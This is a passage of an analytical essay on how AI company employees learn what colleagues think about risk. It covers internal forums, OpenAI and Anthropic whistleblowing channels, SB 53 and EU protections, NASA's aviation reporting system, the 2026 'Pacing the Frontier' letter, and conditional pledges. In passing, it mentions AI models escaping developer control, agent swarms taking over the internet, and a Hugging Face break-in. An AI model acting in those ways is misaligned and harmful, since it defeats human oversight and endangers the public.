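At a staff question session, employees often submit questions in advance and vote on them, and an executive answers the most popular ones in front of everyone. This forum comes closer than the others to creating common knowledge. But 300 votes for a question about safety mean only that 300 people want to hear the answer, and some of them may expect it to be reassuring.

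Anonymous boards hide posters' names, but if the company runs the board, employees have to trust that the software doesn't record who they are. Blind, an outside app, checks each user's work email and then lets them post under a pseudonym. It has a private section for each company. Managers can't delete posts there, but they can sign up and read them. An outside app can also fail to protect its users. In December 2018 TechCrunch reported that Blind had left some users' email addresses on an exposed server.

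All these forums overrepresent whoever posts most. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried and each posts ten times a month, while 100 of the other 950 each post once. The worried employees write 500 of the 600 posts, or 83%. A reader who counts authors instead of posts would still conclude that 33% of employees are worried, when the true figure is 5%.

If employees think that managers are watching, the board can understate concern instead. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 are worried but only 2% of them dare to post, while 10% of the 400 contented employees do. The board then has 12 worried authors and 40 contented ones, so 23% of the authors are worried, compared with 60% of the staff. Everyone who assumes the authors are representative will wrongly conclude that most of their colleagues are content, so a forum can create pluralistic ignorance.

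A poll with one vote per employee would keep frequent posters from being overrepresented. It would still miss the views of employees who don't vote, but the company could show how many didn't.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had unusually lively forums, including mailing lists, a board for jokes and a regular meeting where anyone could question the company's leaders. In early 2018, employees used them to spread the news that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI, under a contract known as Project Maven. By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter to the chief executive, and more than 4,000 eventually did. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

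The forums helped objectors find one another, but they did not reveal what most staff thought. Google had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5% had signed. Google's retreat doesn't show what most staff thought either, because the company was also facing criticism from the press and academics.

In August 2019 Google issued new rules for internal discussion. It asked employees not to disrupt the workday with "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" and expected managers and moderators to step in when they did. That November it cut its all-staff meetings, long a weekly event, to one a month and limited them to products and business strategy, partly because people kept leaking what executives said there.

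Google had legitimate reasons for this. Some employees found the arguments hostile or distracting, and executives who expect leaks will not answer frankly. But a Pentagon contract is business, politics and news at once, so an employee can't easily tell whether she may post about it. The most cautious people will probably stop posting first, which leaves the forum to those who worry least about the rules. Nobody has published measurements of what Google's staff believed about one another before and after the change, so we don't know how it affected pluralistic ignorance.

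### Debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Reports from 2026 suggest that staff at both companies argue about risk fairly openly. That November, insiders told the press about disagreement over whether to keep training new models. OpenAI's president had earlier dropped a planned political donation after researchers attacked it.

Asked how they would report a breach of the company's safety rules, an Anthropic employee said they would simply post in the most suitable Slack channel, usually a public one, and felt very confident that colleagues would welcome it. For some confidential projects, they would use a private channel instead.

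This is a good sign, but someone who happily discusses such things online under their own name is a poor guide to how safe a nervous new hire feels. The exception for confidential projects also matters because companies restrict access most tightly to their newest models. Fewer colleagues can therefore see a concern about a new model than one about a product already on sale.

Neither company has published how many of its employees post about risk. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the debate involves half the staff or the same 50 people every week, and most insiders probably can't either. OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken employees in October may have changed who is willing to take part.

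### A safety concern at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In January 2026, it replaced this three-page document with a 13-page one (OpenAI, 2026).

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI believes that a new model has had too little testing. The company encourages her to discuss it with her team first. If that fails, or she would rather not, she can go to the Compliance department or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who she is.

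The next steps depend on whether she is alleging misconduct. If she reports that somebody intentionally broke a safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. She gets an update within 30 days unless circumstances are unusual.

If she reports only that she thinks the testing is inadequate, OpenAI treats her report as an "AI Safety Concern", for which it sets no deadlines. Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and close the matter, or it may take her concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells her when the review is over.

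The review therefore works best for a danger that OpenAI's leaders have not heard about. If they have already considered the risk and an engineer thinks they misjudged it, Compliance can close her case without anyone reassessing it. This will disappoint an engineer who expected a second opinion, but it is defensible, because somebody has to make the final decision and a compliance officer is rarely the best person to overrule it.

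An engineer may also struggle to tell which kind of report she is making. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it treats intentional violations of safety policies as misconduct. She will seldom know whether a colleague broke a rule on purpose.

OpenAI shares a report only with the few people who need to know. This protects the employee who wrote it, but the rest of her team never hears of it. Even if OpenAI delays a launch because of her report, her colleagues may assume a technical problem caused the delay.

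### A safety concern at Anthropic

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling the dangers of more capable models.

An Anthropic employee writes her report on a platform from an outside company, NAVEX. She can use a personal device, and she gets a random password to log in again and answer questions. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the company published the policy. A complaint about the officer goes to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and at least one outsider has objected that an employee with a complaint about him would want to take it to someone else.

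The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, says that in early 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help people who are unsure. Anthropic told the institute that it also covers credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. But it handles many other matters under an unpublished internal policy, so outsiders can't check how well that works.

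A channel for reporting broken rules covers only the concerns that those rules address. Reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if it became too dangerous. When a company promises less, employees can report fewer of their concerns as breaches, even if they are just as worried as before.

### Whether the channels work

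The index scored each company's whistleblowing policy out of 10. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and the other five each scored 1.0 or less. The gaps between the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, which its policy clearly offers, and correcting that would raise its score to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgment and feedback, although the deadlines for these do not apply to safety concerns.

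AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The new policy still gave employees no way to appeal an outcome and no evidence that Compliance is independent of the company's lawyers and executives.

Both assessments mainly grade what companies have written, not how they treat the people who report. All nine companies scored zero on measuring how well their reporting systems work, for instance by tracking how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Without such figures, an employee can't tell how many others have used the channel.

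The institute also recommends that companies run an anonymized survey, with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. A good result would be reassuring, but it would not show whether staff know how worried their colleagues are.

Some insiders seem to distrust internal reporting channels. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page calling on companies to publish their policies, reports that many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One survey respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. A former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken part in whistleblowing training. These findings show that such fears exist but not how common they are, because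 AIWI does not say how many people they are based on and it campaigns for better channels.

AIWI also warns that internal reporting can be riskier than going straight to a regulator. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. About three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award winners had first raised the problem inside their organizations, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who started internally would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. A company also can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has reported it, so the comparison supports anonymity more than it supports avoiding internal channels.

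### What the law guarantees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text published by FindLaw, a company must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who made a report. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy promised neither, though OpenAI may do both in practice.

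If an employee suing for retaliation shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This helps employees because the two sides usually give different reasons for a firing. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation.

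LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act lets any employee report a violation of the law, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court may have to decide whether that means a small safety team or a large part of the company. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so the threat of a lawsuit is the stronger deterrent.

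The EU's AI Office has run an encrypted reporting tool since November 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that whistleblowers can get updates and answer questions while staying anonymous. The office should tell them what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

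Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act from retaliation. Before then, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality. On the same day, the AI Office gained the power to investigate makers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A report can therefore now lead to an investigation or a fine. But an engineer fired in San Francisco for reporting a breach would probably still have to rely on American law for protection.

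There is no federal equivalent yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass such protections. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they might expose trade secrets, though Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, which might include SB 53 and its whistleblower protections.

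### Worries that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or other violations. But an employee of an AI company may worry about something that is legal because no legislature has considered it. How well SB 53 protects her depends on which of the three worries described earlier she has.

California law gives an employee the least protection if she is worried about a product fault. Suppose she thinks a chatbot's medical advice could kill 40 people. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI adds that only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. Bad medical advice would therefore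 not count even if it killed more than 50 people. New York, by contrast, protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

Concerns about safety practice can be easier to report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so any employee can report a breach to the authorities as a violation of the law. But the company writes the framework, and if it openly changes the rules to allow two weeks of testing instead of six, an engineer who thinks two weeks is reckless has no violation to report.

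If she doubts that anyone should build such systems at all, she may not qualify, even though loss of control is on the list. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", and a conviction that the whole industry is moving too fast may not be specific enough. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, expects similar trouble with newer risks, such as extremely persuasive AI systems.

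Lawmakers have reasons to limit these protections, since a company could hardly keep a secret or overrule an employee if the law protected every sincere disagreement. But another limit in SB 53 matters more for pluralistic ignorance, because it leaves an engineer legally safest when she raises concerns where her colleagues won't hear them. The law protects a covered employee who tells the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. That list doesn't include posting in a company-wide chat channel. US labor law separately protects most employees who discuss their pay and working conditions with one another, but a danger to the public may not count as a working condition.

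### How pilots report mistakes

American aviation has a system that both alerts the authorities and informs colleagues. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

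The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began running the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

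NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the person for details. They then remove whatever could identify them and return the part of the form that carries their name, stamped with the date. A pilot can use this slip as proof if the FAA later finds that she broke a rule. The FAA will still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license, provided that she

- sent the report within ten days,
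- broke the rule by accident,
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

If a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the people who can fix it. It also puts many reports in a public database and retells some in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. If a system like this had existed in 1974, TWA's crews might have read about the United flight.

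The number of reports and the program's 50-year history are good evidence that people in aviation trust it, but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

### Making reports visible to colleagues

The immunity rule would be the hardest part to copy. It rewards pilots for admitting their own mistakes, while a worried engineer usually objects to someone else's decision. It also protects pilots from the FAA but not from their airlines, and the engineer mostly fears her employer. A company could still use a version of the rule for researchers who admit, for example, to running a dangerous test without the required safeguards.

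NASA's independence would be easier to copy. An outside organization could receive reports from several AI companies, remove the identifying details and pass on the rest. It would need technical staff who could judge the reports, and so would governments. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert for this reason.

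The published summaries are the feature most likely to reduce pluralistic ignorance. Large developers in California already have to share reports with their directors every quarter, so they could send all staff a version without identifying details. Staff might learn from it that 11 people had raised concerns about testing and that the company had delayed one release as a result. SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to produce a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymized totals of covered employees' reports to the state.

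Keeping reports anonymous is harder in an AI company than in aviation. A pilot's report could have come from any of thousands of cockpits, but perhaps five people know enough to describe a particular flaw in an unreleased model. Combining reports from several companies would make individuals harder to identify, but an engineer would then learn little about her own colleagues' concerns.

A summary of reports could make pluralistic ignorance worse. NASA warns people not to use the reports it collects to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried, but the average employee guesses that only 150 are. If a bulletin announces that 11 people have filed reports, readers may take 11 as the number who are worried and lower their guesses.

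The company could avoid this by printing the result of an anonymous survey next to the number of reports. It could also let each employee anonymously add themselves once to a concern somebody else has reported, using random codes like those that protect survey respondents. Escrow systems, which hold reports until enough of them match, also depend on counting people who share a concern. If 240 people add themselves, everyone learns that at least 240 colleagues are worried, well above the average guess of 150.

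## Open letters and conditional pledges

An open letter also counts the people who share a concern, but in public and usually by name. An engineer who finds 300 names under a letter learns that at least 300 people support it. She knows her colleagues can read the same page, and they know she can, so the list soon becomes common knowledge in a way that 300 confidential reports would not.

Unlike a poll, signatures also show who is willing to speak. The team member with a threshold of 20 kept quiet after reading the poll result in a private message, because she had no evidence that anyone would join her. Seeing 20 names under a letter would give her that evidence.

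The number of signatures on an open letter is only a minimum count of the people who agree with it. People who didn't sign may disagree, but they may also be afraid, dislike one sentence, or never have received the link. Organizers can bring the count closer to the true number by choosing wording that many people accept, allowing anonymous signatures, and recruiting senior people early so that nobody junior has to go first. The best-known letter from AI company staff combined all three, and each made the signatures a little harder to interpret.

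### The statement of July 2026

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names the organizers as two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

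A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first day lists 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,290 within two days, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 on August 2.

Each anonymous entry shows only an employer. Readers cannot check it, so its value depends on whether the organizers confirmed where the person worked. Organizers also have to decide whose names to publish. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the 2023 statement on extinction, built a system to verify signers by email and published only the names of sufficiently prominent signers, to give the statement more authority. That makes sense for impressing a government, but it makes the list less useful to an employee who wants to know what her colleagues think.

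The July list included recruiters, account executives and junior engineers, but it began with the most senior people. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the first four names, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was seventh. Anthropic employees were unlikely to seem disloyal for agreeing with him, but some still signed anonymously. They may have been worried about strangers online, future employers or immigration officials rather than their managers. Only five of the first 70 comments came from anonymous signers, perhaps because a comment can reveal who wrote it.

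### What share of the staff signed

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces estimates that Andrew Trask made on the evening of July 28.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The number of employees is the weakest part of these estimates. LinkedIn counts people who say they work at a company, which can include contractors and people who have left, and it misses anyone without a profile. The share of Anthropic employees who had signed would be 14% if the company had 4,000 employees and 8% if it had 7,000.

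The Google figure also relies on a staff count of 10,219, which is far too low for the whole company. If that count covers only DeepMind, the share of DeepMind's staff who signed was probably below 1.9%, because the signers listed their employer as Google and at least one worked for its cloud business.

Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name. Employers' names also appear next to the comments, so the search may have counted some people twice, but the effect would be small.

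The ranking of the three companies would probably stay the same with better data. But even at Anthropic, only about one in ten employees had signed. The share was higher among prominent researchers, according to thezvi, so the signers were not representative of the staff.

### Signing so that others would know

Some signers said they joined partly to change what people believed about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped that people at the various companies, in China and in the United States would all see that the others wanted to slow down too, which he wrote is "when coordination becomes possible".

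Klingner's comment was about people in other companies and countries, whom he would rarely meet, rather than his own colleagues. Another signer, an anonymous Anthropic employee, wrote that outsiders did not realize that "the debate inside the companies" was about whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. By that account, concern was not hidden at Anthropic. If pluralistic ignorance existed, it may have been stronger between companies than within them.

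### What a mild text can reveal

The wording suited people with very different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

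thezvi credits this breadth to several choices in the drafting. The text separated preparing to slow down from actually doing so, used the word "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out that AI might kill everyone.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of superintelligence, thought the result was too mild, in criticism quoted by thezvi. The opening line was that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it that way. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a reader might take it to mean models that occasionally break into other companies' computers, while a signer might mean machines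 that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

Soares was still glad that the statement existed, and thezvi answered that far fewer people would have signed it if it had included the word "stop". A milder text attracts more signers but reveals less about each of them. In the team of 100, suppose that 54 of the 60 worried members and 28 of the 40 others would sign a mild letter. A colleague reading the 82 names could be only 66% sure that any given signer is worried, compared with 60% for a member picked at random. If 18 worried members and one unworried member signed a blunter letter, each signer would be 95% likely to be worried. The mild letter shows broad agreement on a small request, while the blunter one shows that at least some colleagues are seriously alarmed.

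A mild letter can even hide how alarmed its signers are. Drake Thomas of Anthropic was very happy to have signed, but his own view was much darker than the text. thezvi quotes Thomas's rough estimate of a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. If Thomas had not written this separately, his colleagues would have seen only a signature like Hadfield's.

Readers can also take a signature to mean more than the signer intended. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the statement's warning in a letter telling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, which many of the signers had not wanted.

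### Stronger words in September

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on the July statement's first day that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace the technology, and Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed.

Six weeks later, some of the signers went much further. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with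 our lives’*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one colleague who backed Coxon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the company, which he believed was "trying its best", and a count of Coxon's supporters would not show this disagreement.

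Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger had all signed the July letter, so their colleagues already knew they were concerned. In September, colleagues learned how strongly the three felt. That is still useful information, particularly because the July letter was mild enough for both Thomas and Hadfield to sign.

Company leaders followed on September 12. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei published a plan for slowing development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined the call for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

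Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so they could watch safety practices from inside. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. But Huamani (2026) found in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Four endorsements in nine hours look like a small cascade. A chief executive who fears losing ground to rivals has less to fear once a rival has made the same promise. But chief executives' words are poor evidence of their private concern. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in Axios that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals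 for mandatory outside audits. An executive who talks about danger while lobbying against audits may be expressing more concern than he feels, or may want different rules.

### Whether the signatures were a cascade

At least three explanations fit the signatures of summer 2026. People may have discovered that their colleagues shared a worry they had been afraid to voice, and then dared to voice it, as in the 1989 protests in Leipzig. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, may have made people more worried. Or people who had long been openly worried may have signed because their leaders approved.

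The timing of the signatures doesn't fit the first explanation well. Of the 1,324 people on the list on August 2, 86% had signed by the end of the first day. The list gained 90 names the next day, another 69 by the morning of July 30, and only 31 in the three days after that. If publication had set off a cascade, most of the people it brought in should have signed afterward. A cascade could have happened earlier, while the letter was circulating privately, if people could see who had already signed. The organizers could check this from the order of the signatures.

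The break-in probably persuaded some people, but the case that it was the main cause of the statement is weaker than it looks. On June 4, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If the disclosure prompted the statement, the organizers had only a week to agree on a text and gather more than 1,100 signatures. Notebookcheck presented the break-in as the trigger, citing a comment it misattributed to Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist. Dawn Song of Meta wrote the comment, and she cited tests of AI's hacking skills without mentioning the break-in.

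Of the 70 comments in the first day's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, only one explicitly mentions Hugging Face. Many more describe the speed of progress or the race between companies, which suggests that most commenters had been worried for longer than a week. The break-in may still have mattered to OpenAI's staff, who may have preferred not to bring up their employer's embarrassment.

There is better evidence that leaders' approval encouraged staff to sign. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios, so its employees were not defying him by signing. The share of staff who signed was also highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several founders had signed. However, Anthropic is known for its focus on safety and probably attracts more worried people, so it might have had the highest share even if its leaders had not backed the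 statement.

The causes of what happened in September are even harder to separate. Coxon's resignation may have encouraged his colleagues, but it came just after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a model so capable that some of the company's leaders spoke of AGI. Amodei's plan came four days after the resignation, and OpenAI had published its own proposals shortly before the plan. Both companies had probably begun preparing before Coxon resigned.

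Leaders' approval seems to explain more of the July signatures than the release of hidden views does. The two explanations are compatible, since people may have hidden their worry because they didn't know their leaders would tolerate it. To test this, someone would have had to ask staff in June how many of their colleagues would sign, and ask again in August. The letter surprised some outsiders, but that doesn't show that people inside had misjudged one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, who had left OpenAI in 2024, became more optimistic about humanity's choices when he saw it.

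### Letters written against the bosses

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing employees' promises not to criticize them, to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish people who went public after internal channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

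Employees had reason to doubt that such a letter would help. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar sequence in which idealistic employees speak out, the company breaks up their team, and a spokesperson announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter criticized their employers' treatment of critics, only weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2026, more than 1,100 people signed a letter asking the government for help, and they had their employers' approval. Because the circumstances were so different, the rise in signers does not mean that concern had grown 87-fold. Two of the 13, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, signed both letters by name.

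In February 2026, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*. The US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The signers urged their own companies to hold to the same limits. They argued that the department was playing the companies off against one another, which could work only while employees did not know where the others stood.

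This was an unusually direct attempt to correct what employees at different companies believed about each other's views. It also showed that common knowledge among employees may do little to constrain their employer, which can know what they want and still sign a contract that many of them dislike. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days and said it included similar protections, though some critics doubted that these were strong enough. Curi writes that researchers complicated Anthropic's own negotiations with the Pentagon, so staff opinion had some effect.

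### When nearly everyone signs

The letter demanding Sam Altman's return to OpenAI was the most successful in the industry's history, but it may be the worst guide to what people thought. After the board fired him in November 2023, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed the letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days of being fired.

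Once 91% of the staff had signed, the 70 who had not stood out. An employee who disagreed could expect her colleagues to notice that her name was missing, and to hold it against her if Altman returned. She also stood to lose money if the company fell apart, because employees had been about to sell some of their shares. The pressures that discourage people from signing a letter when few others have signed can therefore push them to sign once most have.

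The letter could have reached 91% with only 60% of employees sincerely supporting it, if all of them signed and about three-quarters of the rest signed just to go along. The 60% is invented, but it is consistent with the count. One OpenAI research paper had nine authors still at the company, and only five of them had signed when someone checked. This hints that support varied between teams, but nine people is a tiny group, and somebody probably noticed it because it was unusual.

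This letter could make readers overestimate how much employees agreed with it, and the July 2026 statement could make them underestimate it. An employee with doubts about the letter might have thought that only 70 people had any, when hundreds of the signers might have shared some of hers. A worried employee at DeepMind might have thought, after the July statement, that only 2% of her colleagues agreed with her. Letting verified employees sign anonymously helps with both problems, because nobody can tell who didn't sign when some of the entries have no names.

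### Pledges that take effect together

Another weakness of an open list is that somebody has to sign first. Suppose each of 100 employees will sign once 30 others have. The list starts empty, so nobody signs, even though all 100 would be willing to sign together.

If each of 100 employees is willing to be named publicly only alongside at least 30 others, nobody will be the first to sign an open list, but a conditional pledge can attract all 100. Each employee gives her name to an organizer, who promises to publish nothing until 31 people have signed. She risks nothing by going first if the organizer keeps that promise. When the 31st person signs, the organizer publishes all the names at once, and the other 69 employees can sign too because they now see more than 30 names.

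The organizer still has to choose the right number. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 have a threshold of 10, 30 have a threshold of 40, and 50 would never sign. An open list again stays empty. A pledge that takes effect at 11 names gets the first 20 and then stalls, because the next group is waiting for 40. A pledge set at 41 can bring in both groups, for 50 names, but one set at 60 never takes effect.

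The organizer could do better by letting each person state their threshold in confidence. The organizer could then find the largest number *k* such that at least *k* people would sign alongside *k* − 1 others, and publish those people's names. Here *k* is 50. In Granovetter's example of a crowd that stalls after one rioter, all 100 people would join under this rule, because each has a threshold of 99 or less. The rule finds the largest group whose members would all sign together, whereas an open process starts from zero and stops as soon as nobody else will join.

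People may also care who else signs. A junior engineer might require two managers among the signers, or five people from her own team. The July 2026 statement gave its early signers similar assurance without a formal rule. The count reached 1,134 on the first day, so the organizers had probably collected most of the names beforehand, and few people had to appear in public alone.

Legal scholars have studied the same idea as a way to report misconduct. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic's 2012 article *Information Escrows* proposed that a victim of harassment could leave an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only if someone else accused the same person. The nonprofit Callisto built a system of this kind for sexual assault on American college campuses. A student records what happened and who did it, and the system checks whether another student has named the same person. In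 a later version, if there is a match, a counselor contacts each student and explains their options.

An escrow for AI risk would have to match reports by concern instead of by the person named. Two reports from students match if they name the same attacker, but one engineer might write "the March evaluation was too short" and another "we don't know what this model can do", and somebody would have to decide whether those are the same concern. Offering a fixed statement to sign avoids this problem, but it leaves out any worry that the organizer didn't think of.

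A pledge to be named is fulfilled as soon as the names appear, but people who pledge to act must still follow through after enough others have signed. The Anthropic researcher who said he would probably quit if large fractions of his counterparts at rival companies would act too seems an ideal candidate for a pledge to act. He could promise to resign if, say, 200 people at each of three other companies made the same promise. But once the last signature arrived, every signer would be tempted to let the others leave first. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 never had to decide whether to follow through, because Altman returned.

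### The person who holds the names

Until a pledge takes effect, its organizer has a list of the employees who are willing to criticize the company but afraid to do so alone, and their managers might want to see it. If 12 people have signed a pledge that needs 31 signatures and the list leaks, those 12 are worse off than if they had signed an open letter, because they never agreed to be named in such a small group.

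The company is therefore a bad choice to hold the list, and so is any employee whose laptop it can search. An outside lawyer or nonprofit is safer, though hackers can still break in and a court might order it to hand over its records. Deleting the names on a fixed date would limit the harm, provided people believe the deletion will happen.

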